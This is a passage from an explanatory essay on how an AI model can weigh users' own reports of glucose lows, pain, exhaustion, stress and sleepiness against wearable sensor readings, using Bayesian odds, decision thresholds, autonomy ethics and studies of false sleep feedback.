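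Insurers and clinics are mostly outside the ban too. Emotion recognition there counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. These were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

### Questions for the assistant's designer

1. **Would the assistant believe the same words from another speaker?** Change the name, sex, race, psychiatric history or past drug use, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. Run identical prompts several times first, because models also change their answers at random. Young and Matthews cite a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7 per cent of repeated pairs. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) sets out a more exact test, in which a model receives reports about coloured chips from, for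 example, a Black female professor or a white schoolboy. Researchers can then calculate how much it trusts each of them.
2. **Does the contrary evidence measure the thing the user is talking about?** The Yale charts recorded doses, and NarxCare scores risk. Neither measures pain.
3. **Are the sources against the user independent?** If a summary, a score and a doctor's note all rest on the same appointment, the assistant should count them once.
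4. **What could the user say that would change the answer?** If nothing could, the assistant isn't treating their report as evidence. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* recommends treating an AI's output as a provisional hypothesis to explore and test, which for an assistant would usually mean asking the user a question.
5. **Can the user see the label and correct it?** Kathryn could have explained about her dogs if someone had shown her the list of prescriptions.
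6. **Are other users reporting the same thing?** If so, someone should check the equipment before the assistant tells the next user that it is working.

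## Weigh the two sources and choose whether to defer

An assistant that knows what a statement is about and roughly how reliable each source is still has to combine the two sources. Doctors have a standard method for this. They estimate how likely it is that something is wrong, then check whether that is likely enough to justify a particular response. With this method, an assistant can often choose a good response without settling which source is right.

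### Turning evidence into odds

The estimate uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a condition before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the condition is present, divided by how often it appears when the condition is absent. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence for the condition, 0.1 is equally strong evidence against it, and 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

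The Melbourne study of worried caregivers shows where such a ratio comes from. The predictive values in Don't Forget the Bubbles, 6.9 per cent for worry and 98.2 per cent for no worry, imply roughly these numbers of children:

| | Intensive care | No intensive care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver worried | 326 | 4,395 | 4,721 |
| Caregiver not worried | 351 | 19,167 | 19,518 |
| Total | 677 | 23,562 | 24,239 |

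About 48 per cent of the children who needed intensive care had a worried caregiver (the sensitivity). So did 19 per cent of those who didn't, so the specificity is 81 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 48/19, or about 2.5, for worry and 52/81, or about 0.64, for no worry.

Before anyone asks the caregiver, a child in this group has a 2.8 per cent risk of needing intensive care. The risk rises to about 7 per cent if the caregiver is worried and falls to 1.8 per cent if not. These results only reproduce the figures we started with, but we can also apply the ratios to a child with a different starting risk, assuming that child's caregiver notices trouble equally well. For a child who starts at 10 per cent, the risk is about 22 per cent if the caregiver is worried and just under 7 per cent if not. A doctor who was concerned at 10 per cent would be unlikely to send the child home at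 7 per cent.

### When two sources count as one and a half

That 22 per cent is too high if the doctor based the 10 per cent on the child's vital signs. A parent may be worried because the child is breathing fast, which the monitor has already measured, so the same evidence would be counted twice.

In Mills and colleagues, adjustment lowers the odds ratio from 4.04 to 1.72, which shows roughly how much the two overlap. An odds ratio is the likelihood ratio for a "yes" divided by the likelihood ratio for a "no". If parents of children who don't need intensive care still worry 19 per cent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.72 corresponds to likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 0.9. A parent's worry then raises the estimated risk from 10 per cent to 14, which is still useful to know but well below 22.

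An assistant can multiply the two sources' likelihood ratios only if their errors are independent, meaning that among people in the same condition, a mistake by one source doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on forensic tests for fake honey, gives an example in which three findings, each with a ratio of 5, combine to give 125 if they are independent. If two of them might be strongly correlated, the paper suggests cautiously counting only one of those two, which reduces the combined ratio to 25.

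Repeating a measurement doesn't solve this problem. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that even a weak test gives a reliable answer after enough repetitions, provided the repetitions are independent given the person's true state. A glucose sensor squashed under a sleeping person's arm might produce twelve low readings in an hour, all caused by the pressure. One fingertip blood test would be much better evidence than the next twelve readings.

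What a user reports can also depend on the device. *The challenge of assessing impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in diabetes* points out that alarms often go off before glucose falls low enough for people to feel symptoms, so some users no longer know what their symptoms would be. If a user says "I think I'm going low" just after an alarm, they may be relying on the alarm rather than on how they feel. The assistant learns more if it asks how they feel before mentioning the glucose reading.

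### How likely is likely enough

Suppose that acting brings a net benefit B if the condition is present and a cost C if it is absent, and that p is the probability that it is present. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p / (1 − p) > C / B

The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this way of thinking to medicine. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as a probability, 1/(1 + B/C). If a finger-prick test causes 1 unit of trouble (C) and catching a dangerous low saves 100 (B), the test is worth doing whenever the chance of a low is above about 1 per cent.

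Thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very likely because it kills quickly, with chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh the two errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 per cent. His threshold odds are 1 to 4, so he must think missing a cancer is four times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy.

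The main weakness is that somebody has to choose values for C and B, and nobody has measured the misery of a finger-prick in the same units as a seizure. Often a rough guess will do, because the probability is far from the threshold. When the probability is close to the threshold, the person who bears the consequences usually has the best claim to set the values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Someone who hates needles might set C at 10 instead of 1 for a finger-prick, which would raise their threshold to about 9 per cent.

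Every response has its own threshold. The same 5 per cent chance might justify a question and a finger-prick but not an ambulance.

### "I feel fine" and a reading of 52

To weigh the user's statement in the glucose case, we need to know how often people miss their lows. Søholm, Broadley and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of hypoglycaemia on daily functioning among adults with diabetes*, followed 594 adults on insulin for 70 days. The participants wore a glucose sensor whose readings they couldn't see, and an app asked them every morning and evening whether they had had a low. The daytime results were as follows:

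| | Sensor found a low | Sensor found no low |
|---|---|---|
| Person reported a low | 16% | 9.2% |
| Person reported none | 11% | 64% |

When the sensor had detected a low, people reported none 41 per cent of the time (11 out of 27), compared with 87 per cent when it hadn't. "I haven't had a low" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. Reporting a low is considerably stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 4.7. The Melbourne parents showed the same asymmetry, and noticing something wrong is usually more informative than noticing nothing.

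The 0.47 probably overstates people's ability to feel a low. Participants kept using their usual glucose monitors and meters, so they had read some of the lows they reported off a screen. The figure is also calculated as if the sensor were always correct, and it covers a whole day, whereas an assistant needs to know whether the person is low at that minute.

We also need a likelihood ratio for the sensor. Lindner, Kuwabara and Holt (2021), in *Non-invasive and minimally invasive glucose monitoring devices*, pooled 15 studies and found a sensitivity of 69.3 per cent and a specificity of 93.3 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 10 for a low reading. Most of those devices are old, and one dates from 1986. Newer ones are more accurate overall but still make mistakes when glucose is low. Lindner and colleagues cite a trial of the FreeStyle Libre 2 in which the sensor missed 24 per cent of levels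 below 60 mg/dL in adults and 28 per cent of its alarms were false. We can't convert those figures directly into a likelihood ratio, because the share of false alarms depends on how often the participants' glucose was low, so we will use 10 as a rough estimate.

Søholm's participants with type 1 diabetes spent 5.9 per cent of their time below 70 mg/dL, which is a reasonable starting point for a similar user. If a user who rarely feels lows notices one in ten, and wrongly thinks they are low 5 per cent of the time when they aren't, then feeling fine has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

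| What the assistant knows | Chance that glucose is below 70 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.9% |
| The sensor shows a low | 39% |
| The sensor shows a low, and an average participant feels fine | 23% |
| The sensor shows a low, and someone who can't feel lows feels fine | 38% |

If a person can't feel lows, "I feel fine" changes the estimate by one percentage point. Such people also have severe lows more often, as *Impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia remains prevalent in adults with type 1 diabetes* confirmed in a survey of 189 adults.

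All of these estimates are too low for a reading of 52, because the ratio of 10 covers every reading below the cut-off, including many only just below it. A reading of 52 would have to be wrong by a wide margin for the true level to be normal. But even 23 per cent is far above the 1 per cent threshold for a finger-prick, and above the 9 per cent threshold of the person who hates needles. The assistant should push back without trying to convince the user that they are low. If a meter is within reach, the test takes a minute. Otherwise, the user should take fast-acting sugar anyway, since one unnecessary glass of juice does little harm.

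The makers and regulators of these sensors give much the same advice. Dexcom's *Safety Information* tells users to rely on a finger-prick test when readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. *Post-bariatric hypoglycaemia*, a review of low blood sugar after weight-loss surgery, recommends a blood test both when symptoms occur and when the sensor reads low, because a sensor can show a false low while glucose is changing fast.

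The same calculation applies if this user feels shaky and thinks they are low, but the monitor shows 110. Feeling low multiplies the odds of a low by about 4.7, and the normal reading multiplies them by about 0.33. If the two are independent, the chance of a low is still around 9 per cent, which also justifies a finger-prick. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Beyond Intensive Insulin Therapy in Type 2 Diabetes* similarly warns that a short sensor recording should not override persistent symptoms or a suspected low.

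Søholm and colleagues' main result was that lows detected only by the sensor were not significantly linked with people's later energy, mood or thinking, while lows that people reported were. This gives the assistant some reason not to make a fuss about every brief dip to 68. But the study can't show whether an unfelt low is dangerous while it lasts, because the researchers excluded severe episodes and participants rated their own functioning, often hours later.

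### Pain, exhaustion and calm

When a user rates their pain at 8 out of 10, a normal heart rate hardly changes the odds that they are in severe pain. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of people in severe pain have a normal resting heart rate, compared with 90 per cent of people who aren't. The likelihood ratio is 80/90, or about 0.89. If the user's report alone makes severe pain 95 per cent likely, the normal heart rate lowers that to about 94 per cent.

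Even so, a normal heart rate would have to be more than 19 times as common among people without severe pain as among people with it for the user to be more likely wrong than right. The calm face adds little evidence that the user is wrong.

So the assistant should defer to the person on whether it hurts. But it can't tell from the pain rating of 8 or the heart rate whether the cause is dangerous, so it needs to ask where the pain is, when it started and what other symptoms came with it. It should recommend emergency help for crushing chest pain, or for a headache that reached its worst within a minute, even if the watch shows a heart rate of 65. A wasted trip to hospital is a much greater burden than a finger-prick, but a missed heart attack is bad enough that the threshold for recommending emergency help should stay low.

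The recovery score of 92 is no evidence against the user's exhaustion. It would be only if high scores were clearly rarer on mornings when people feel exhausted. The nearest measurement is from the Leiden students, whose tiredness had a correlation of about −0.08 with Garmin's energy score. With a correlation that weak, an energy score two standard deviations above a student's average would lower the best guess of their tiredness by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, if the student hadn't said how they felt. Once someone has said that they are exhausted, the score adds practically nothing.

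The assistant should plan the easy day. Missing one training session does little harm, and the user doesn't need a reason to skip it. The score might help a little in finding the cause, because good sleep and a low resting heart rate make some explanations less likely. If the exhaustion has lasted for weeks, or comes with breathlessness or weight loss, the assistant should suggest seeing a doctor and shouldn't delay that because of a run of good morning scores.

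The user's statement "I'm calm" is slightly less reliable than a report of pain, because people misjudge their emotions more often than their pains. But the stress score is no better a basis for correcting them. A message about the score would also bring very little benefit. It might prompt a short walk if the user is tense without noticing, but it might make a calm user tense. With B that small, evidence this weak can't meet the threshold, so the assistant should defer to the user and leave the score out unless they ask about it.

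The assistant should consider the heart rate behind the score separately. If it has stayed at 130 beats per minute for an hour while the user sat on the sofa, the assistant has a fairly good measurement of something unusual and should ask about fever, palpitations, faintness and stimulants. It can ask these questions and still fully accept that the user feels calm.

### Trusting the more worrying source

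In the glucose and pain cases, an assistant could have reached the right answer by believing whichever source was more alarming. Statisticians call this the "OR" rule, or "believe the positive" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*). The rule misses fewer problems than either source alone, but usually raises more false alarms.

Suppose two sources each give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if the errors always coincided and 10 per cent if they never did. With ten independent sources, which is not many for an app that tracks sleep, heart rate, breathing, temperature and so on, the chance rises to about 40 per cent.

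Now suppose that each source detects 70 per cent of real problems and that a problem is present in one check out of a hundred. Raising an alarm when either source detects a problem catches 91 per cent of problems, but the share of alarms that are real falls from about 12 per cent to 9. Users who learn this may stop reading the alarms, as doctors do with drug warnings. Others may pay them too much attention. According to the review of glucose monitoring in type 2 diabetes, some people check repeatedly, mistake a normal rise after a meal for a harmful one, and become anxious or restrict their food unnecessarily. The review doesn't report how common this is.

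A more serious objection is that believing an alarming reading can itself be dangerous. In November 2025 Abbott told users to stop wearing certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that read glucose too low. People who trust false low readings for long enough may eat unnecessary sugar and skip insulin they need. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* records 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. A user wearing one of those sensors who said "I feel fine, that can't be right" may have been giving the best evidence available.

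Similarly, some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps gave false alarms about a blocked tube and stopped delivering insulin until the user responded. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. Stopping the pump because of a possible blockage isn't the cautious response for someone who depends on insulin, though it may look like it.

The rule works much better if the more worrying source determines only whether to check, and the result of the check determines how to treat. If a finger-prick wrongly confirmed low blood sugar 2 per cent of the time, independently of the other two sources, false alarms would fall from 9.75 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. It is still sensible to take some sugar while looking for a meter, but not to skip insulin for an afternoon because of an unconfirmed reading. For a stress score, the only equivalent of the finger-prick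 is to ask the user, who has already said how they feel.

### Correcting a belief and overriding a choice

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill says others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

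The threshold formula helps show where that line falls. The probability p is a matter of evidence, and a user can be wrong about it. The ratio C/B depends mostly on what the user cares about. An assistant that says "the monitor shows 52" is correcting the user's estimate of p, but one that changes their training plan without telling them, or messages their sister without permission, is replacing their C/B with its own.

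Djulbegovic and colleagues use blood thinners to show how people with the same risks can reasonably make different choices. After the first few months of treatment for a clot, continuing the drug lowers the chance of another clot but raises the chance of a serious bleed. Suppose the drug prevents 80 per cent of clots and causes a serious bleed in 2 per cent of people. Someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should continue if their risk of a clot is above 2.5 per cent (0.02/0.8). Someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad should continue only if their risk is above 7.5 per cent. If both have a risk of 5 per cent, the first should continue and the second should stop.

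A user's wording often shows which kind of disagreement it is. A user who says "That can't be right, I feel fine" is disputing p, and the assistant should respond with evidence. One who says "I know it's 68, I'll eat after this meeting" is disputing C/B, and the assistant can mention the risk and then drop the subject. "I'm not bothered about that" is harder to classify, because the user may have weighed the risk or may never have understood it. The assistant should make sure the user has the facts before treating that answer as a choice.

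### When other people are at risk

The tired driver can accept a risk to themselves, but the cyclist in the next lane hasn't agreed to it. Part of B now concerns other people, and the user's preferences can't reduce that part to zero.

"I'm fine to drive" is weak evidence here, because feelings of sleepiness level off over several short nights while attention keeps getting worse. Crash data give a rough idea of the danger. Tefft (2018), in *Acute sleep deprivation and culpable motor vehicle crash involvement*, compared US drivers who had caused a crash with drivers whose crash was not their fault. Compared with drivers who had slept seven to nine hours in the previous day, the odds of having caused the crash were 1.9 times as high for those who had slept five to six hours and about 15 times as high for those who had slept less than four. The study counted only the most recent day's sleep,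 so it can't show what five such nights in a row would add.

Doubling a small risk can still leave a small risk. Suppose a rested driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash on a long motorway journey, and sleeping only five hours would add about another 1 in 11,000. Postponing the journey is worthwhile if a crash is more than 11,000 times as bad as the delay, which is clearly true of a fatal crash but clearly not of a dented bumper. The case for staying at home is much weaker for a ten-minute trip to the shops at noon than for four hours on the road after midnight.

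The assistant can speak up before resolving this, because a warning takes only a few seconds to read. The first time the user mentions driving, it should push back, point to the five short nights, and suggest leaving after a proper sleep, sharing the driving or taking a train. If the user reports nodding off, drifting out of the lane or not remembering the last few miles, it should be much firmer and advise stopping somewhere safe. Those are self-reports too, and the assistant should believe them whatever the sleep log shows.

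When someone plans to drive after a run of short nights, persuasion is about as far as the assistant should go. It can also decline to help with the dangerous part, such as planning an overnight drive without stops, but it shouldn't tell anyone else. British doctors may inform the licensing authority about a patient who keeps driving against medical advice, but they are expected to try persuasion first, and they have examined the patient. A sleep log from a wristband is far weaker evidence, and nearly all the drivers it flagged would have arrived safely. If the assistant reported people, they would also soon learn to take the wristband off or stop mentioning their plans, and then it couldn't warn them.

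If the user is about to drive, low glucose also puts other people at risk. Under British rules, drivers who use insulin should treat the low first, then wait until 45 minutes after their glucose has returned to normal before driving. The wait applies even if the user reports feeling fine, because the brain can take longer to recover than the glucose reading.

### When the user may not be able to decide

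Mill's exception for people who can't think clearly applies to the glucose case, because people with low blood sugar make worse decisions, including the decision to ignore a warning about it. The user's refusal may not reflect what they want.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, offers a workable way to decide when to defer. Everyone must assume that an adult can make their own decisions unless there is evidence to the contrary, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that they can't. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so someone with a glucose level of 45 at 3 p.m. may be unable to decide about driving then but able to by 4 p.m.

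An assistant can't properly assess a user's capacity through chat, but it can notice warning signs, such as muddled replies from someone who usually writes clearly, or a user asking a question they answered two minutes ago. A reading of 52 makes those signs more worrying because it suggests a cause. A high stress score or an old psychiatric diagnosis doesn't. The assistant should not treat the user's disagreement with it as a warning sign.

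If the signs are there, the assistant should stop explaining, give one simple instruction, to take sugar now, and then ask whether anyone is nearby. It should not contact anyone unless the user has agreed to that beforehand, and the best time to ask is when the user is well. Many glucose apps let users choose a relative to receive alerts about lows. If a user who set this up later becomes confused and tries to reverse it, following the earlier choice respects them more than obeying the later one.

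### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Examples | What should change the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | The user is describing an experience, or making an informed choice that mainly affects them, and the device doesn't measure what they are talking about | Exhausted with a recovery score of 92; calm with a high stress score; whether pain rated at 8 really hurts | A symptom that could be dangerous; a feeling that lasts for weeks; an unusual reading behind the score |
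| Ask | The statement could mean several things, or a quick answer or test would change what to do next | Where the pain is and when it began; whether the user normally feels their lows; whether they slept without the watch | An answer that points to danger; no answer from someone who may be getting worse |
| Push back | A good measurement or a known risk contradicts a claim about the body or an ability, and the chance of harm is above the threshold for a warning or a check | "I'm fine to drive" after five short nights; "I feel fine" with a glucose reading of 52, where the check should happen at once | A reliable test that supports the user; signs of confusion; danger to other people |
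| Urge immediate help | Serious harm could come within minutes or hours, and waiting for better evidence would cost more than a false alarm | Crushing chest pain with a normal heart rate; a low reading with muddled replies; struggling to breathe with an oxygen reading of 94 | Advice from a clinician or emergency service that has assessed the person |

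## Tell the user about the disagreement

An assistant that asks a question or pushes back should choose its words carefully, because hearing a score can change how a person feels. The clearest evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers gave people false information about their sleep.

### False sleep scores and the day that follows

Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 university staff and students with insomnia a movement-sensing watch and a bedside box. They told participants that the watch would send a sleep-quality score to the box each morning. The box was a text pager, and the researchers had fixed the scores in advance. On each of three mornings it showed either 1, for poor sleep, or 4, for good sleep, and everyone received both scores at least once.

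On days that began with a score of 1, people rated their sleepiness at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 on days that began with a 4. They also had more thoughts such as "I can't cope today", paid more attention to sore eyes and aching muscles, and took more precautions, such as napping or cancelling plans. Yet the watch recorded almost the same amount of sleep, averaging 7.2 hours before the bad scores and 7.3 before the good ones. Semler and Harvey left out six people who hadn't believed the scores, so the results apply only to people who trust their device.

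Gavriloff and colleagues ran a larger version with 63 people who had insomnia (*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, 2018). When they got up, each of them received sham feedback from a watch that they had slept either well or badly. That single message made a medium to large difference by the evening. The 32 people told they had slept badly felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and sleepier or more fatigued (by 0.55) than the 31 told they had slept well.

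This effect is fairly well supported in people with insomnia, since two experiments found it. But neither included people who got no score, so we can't tell whether low scores made people feel worse or high scores made them feel better. Some participants may also have reported what the device led them to expect instead of what they felt. Either way, an assistant that shows a score before asking how the user feels will get a less useful answer, and that answer may make the score look more accurate than it is. If an app shows a poor score at seven and the user reports feeling tired at noon, seeing the score may be part of the reason the two agree.

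Healthy sleepers may be harder to influence. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) emailed 54 of them a sleep score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly based on their sleep diaries. The bad score didn't significantly change how much they worried at bedtime or how they said they slept over the following week. But they received only one score, whereas a tracker gives one every morning. The study also didn't report how tired people felt during the day, which is what the feedback affected in people with insomnia.

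The label on a sensor reading can matter as much as the reading itself. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) describes an experiment by Hollis and colleagues in which people felt more stressed when a display labeled skin-sensor data as stress, and less stressed when it labeled the same data as engagement. This fits Lee and Calvo's warning that a stress alert can cause the stress it reports.

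### Whether a false score changes performance

The best-known study of this question is Draganich and Erdal's *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (2014). The researchers attached 50 students to brainwave equipment and pretended to calculate how much of the previous night each had spent in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They told some students 28.7 per cent, described as above average, and the others 16.2 per cent, described as below average. The students then heard a new number every 1.6 seconds and had to add it to the one before. Students given the higher figure averaged 34.8 correct answers out of 50, and those given the lower figure averaged 22.1. How deeply the students thought they had slept made no difference to their scores.

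That gap is surprisingly large, and the tester knew which figure each student had received. Draganich and Erdal repeated the experiment with 114 students, some in control groups, and a tester who didn't know who had received which figure. The gap halved, to 32.2 versus 26.2. Students given the good figure also thought of more words beginning with a given letter, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on two other tests. One of those was a test of remembering digits, which sleep loss rarely affects, so only the lack of a significant difference on the other test was surprising.

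Draganich and Erdal argue that the students weren't simply behaving as they thought the experimenters wanted. In the control groups, who received no false figure, students' own sleep ratings didn't predict their scores. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because nobody had told those students how well they ought to do.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment exactly. In the nearest follow-up, *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (Rahman and colleagues, 2020), 16 healthy people slept for up to eight hours one night and five the next, with a bedroom clock that sometimes ran fast or slow. They reacted faster after a short night if they thought it had been long, and slower after a long night if they thought it had been short. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and say it needs confirming with outcomes chosen in advance. By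 contrast, Gavriloff and colleagues found almost no difference in their participants' reaction-time test (0.12 standard deviations), though 63 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

So it is still unclear whether a false score changes what people can do. This matters for the tired driver, because praising their sleep score could make them feel more alert without making them brake any sooner.

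### When the tracker becomes the problem

Some people start to worry about their sleep scores. *Orthosomnia* (Baron and colleagues, 2017) describes patients who sought treatment because their trackers showed too little sleep or too much light or restless sleep. The patients linked these data to how tired they felt, and some began a "perfectionistic quest for the ideal sleep". The researchers modelled the name, which means "correct sleep", on orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating (Rush University, *Sleep trackers can prompt sleep problems*).

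The original paper had only three cases, according to *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia*, which introduced a questionnaire for the problem in 2025. Three cases can show that the problem happens, but not how often. They also can't show that a sleep tracker caused it, since people who already lie awake worrying are more likely than most to buy one.

In *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, Jahrami and colleagues (2024) tried to count cases of orthosomnia among 523 people. A person counted as a case if they owned a sleep tracker, had insomnia symptoms, didn't have severe general anxiety, and scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire about sleep worries. The share of people who counted as cases was 3.0 per cent with the strictest cut-off, 8.6 per cent with the middle one and 14.0 per cent with the most lenient.

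The estimate is weak because it can vary almost fivefold with the cut-off. The definition would also include someone who had slept badly for ten years before getting a watch that tracks sleep. The worry questionnaire wasn't meant to detect orthosomnia, since it draws on statements from insomnia patients in general.

Trackers also seem to help some people. The introduction to *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, a Canadian survey, cites studies that link wearing a tracker with longer and better sleep. In the review *Orthosomnia*, Pham (2026) accepts that the data can be useful and says the danger is in treating it as conclusive about how well someone slept. Sleep depends partly on not trying, so trying hard to improve a sleep score may lower it.

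The harm is plausible and fits the false-score experiments. Nobody knows how common it is, but an assistant should still look out for it. If a user mentions their sleep score before saying how they feel, or goes to bed two hours early to improve it, the assistant could suggest hiding the score for a couple of weeks. *Novel psychotherapies for insomnia*, a 2025 review, favors a sleep diary over a wearable for tracking progress during treatment, because insomnia is a complaint about how sleep feels.

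### What users make of a mismatch

Dritsa and Houben use the term "data-expectation gap" for a mismatch between what a device reports and what its user expected. The term is useful because it leaves open whether either is right. It covers both a watch that counts flights of stairs in a house without any and a poor sleep score after a restful night. They based their account on product reviews, interviews and a study of people using smartwatches in daily life.

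People can respond very differently to errors. Dritsa and Houben describe someone whose tracker counted the vibrations of building work as steps and awarded a badge for 30,000. The person knew the count was wrong but walked another 5,000 steps to earn the next badge. Another person had bought a heart-rate monitor to manage anxiety and stopped using it after hearing that it was inaccurate. Earlier research in their review suggests that people tolerate consistent errors, but much less when their health is at stake. Reactions also depend on how often the device has been wrong before, how much people trust their own bodies, and whether the device explains its readings.

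Exercisers who are more aware of their bodies tend to trust their feelings and use the device mainly for confirmation. Others trust the device too much. In one experiment in the review, people found a system's assessments of their mood plausible even though it produced them at random. So an assistant can't treat a user's "yes, that sounds right" as proof that a label is correct.

Weller, Cassin and Maury (2026), in *Somatic Intelligence*, interviewed five women who used wearables and practised attending to their bodies, along with four psychotherapists who work with bodily sensation. One interviewee, Tori, has had chronic fatigue since catching Covid. She learned from her device's record of exertion to recognise forms of effort she hadn't known how to identify. This could be very valuable for someone whose illness gets worse with overexertion.

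Annie's experience is more ambiguous. She learned to associate particular sensations with the nights when her Fitbit showed more deep or REM sleep. But wrist devices are poor at identifying sleep stages, so she may have learned to associate those sensations with the Fitbit's mistakes. When it shows that she was stressed for over an hour, she says she will "already know I've had a bad day", so she learns little from the message.

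Weller and colleagues worry that people who constantly consult a device may stop paying attention to their bodies. They cite interviews describing athletes who relied on their devices and became worse at running by feel. They also quote Alexandra Carmichael, an early self-tracker who gave it up in 2010 and wrote that she had stopped trusting herself. Nine interviews with people chosen for their interest in bodily awareness can't show how widespread this is. Still, their suggestion that apps use data to prompt people to notice how they feel is sensible, because today's apps usually show the data first and leave little room for the user's own impression.

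### Showing people the gap

Therapists who treat insomnia have been raising this kind of disagreement with patients for about twenty years. In *Altering misperception of sleep in insomnia*, Tang and Harvey (2006) had 48 people with insomnia keep a sleep diary and wear a movement-sensing watch for two nights. They then told half of them that the diary and the watch differed, and had the other half work through their own data to see the difference. Both groups' estimates moved closer to the watch, but the exercise reduced symptoms and distress much more (effect sizes of 0.79 to 1.25) than being told did (−0.06 to 0.31).

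*Intervention to Reduce Misperception* (Harvey and Talbot, 2011) describes a script for a patient who believes she wakes more than 30 times a night. The therapist gives her a hand-held counter to keep under her pillow and press whenever she wakes. In the morning she writes down how many times she thinks she woke, and only then looks at the counter. If it shows three, the therapist asks what she makes of that rather than telling her she was wrong. Harvey and Talbot say that verbal persuasion often doesn't work.

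They also warn therapists to "tread gently", because many patients perceive their sleep accurately. An assistant needs that warning even more than a therapist, because the method assumes the watch is roughly right, which is least likely for people who lie awake without moving.

Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, tested something closer to what an assistant could do. They randomly assigned 113 people with insomnia symptoms to one of two five-week programmes. One group had a session on why diaries and devices differ, saw their Fitbit data daily, and received a weekly report that plotted their diary and Fitbit data and interpreted the gap. The other group wore the same devices without seeing the data, and learned about healthy sleep habits.

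Insomnia scores started at around 17 in both groups (15 or more means moderate insomnia) and fell to 11.2 in the first group and 13.3 in the second, a medium-sized difference. But fatigue and anxiety were about the same in both groups at the end. People's diaries showed 39 minutes less sleep than their Fitbits at the start, and by the end the difference was about 15 minutes in each group.

The explanation therefore seems to have helped without making people agree with the device any more than ordinary sleep advice did. Participants knew which programme they were in and rated their own insomnia, so the true benefit may be smaller. Even so, the trial suggests that an assistant can explain why a person's account of a night differs from the device's data without having to persuade them that the device is right.

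### An order of speaking

None of these studies compared asking first with showing the score first, so the case for the following order is indirect.

1. Ask how the user feels before showing a score, unless they have already said.
2. Acknowledge the answer in plain words, without following it with "but actually".
3. State the reading, what the device measured and how far off it can be.
4. Offer more than one explanation, including a fault in the device.
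5. Suggest a cheap check, such as a finger-prick, a second reading after five minutes' rest, or a note about how tomorrow goes.
6. Say what would call for urgent help.

Asking first gives the assistant an answer that the score hasn't influenced. It may also make the user less suggestible. Semler and Harvey avoided asking participants to estimate their own sleep so that the false scores would be believable. But asking first offers limited protection. Participants in the studies by Gavriloff and colleagues and by Draganich and Erdal rated their symptoms or sleep beforehand, and the false information still affected them, so the third and fourth steps matter too.

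An assistant should say "Your ring logged seven hours, but it can mistake lying still for sleep" rather than overclaim with "You slept for seven hours". In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*, Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026) showed 15 clinicians and researchers a chatbot that starts a conversation when a watch detects stress. The user can confirm the detection, reject it or add context before the chatbot continues. Several of the experts wanted the chatbot to explain what it had noticed, and one suggested the wording "I picked up a bit of stress, maybe your heart rate went up". They warned that overconfident interpretations could misrepresent an ambiguous signal, and that too much caution could make the chatbot less useful. The stress events were simulated and no ordinary users took part, so the study provides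 informed opinions about the design but no evidence that it works.

If a chatbot messages users to ask "How are you feeling?" only when their stress score is high, they will soon learn that the question means their score is high. The chatbot should also ask at ordinary times, though not so often that people stop answering.

Most replies need only two or three of the six steps. If the assistant weighs the evidence and finds that the device's reading has almost no bearing on what the user has described, it can leave the reading out.

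### Pain, exhaustion and driving

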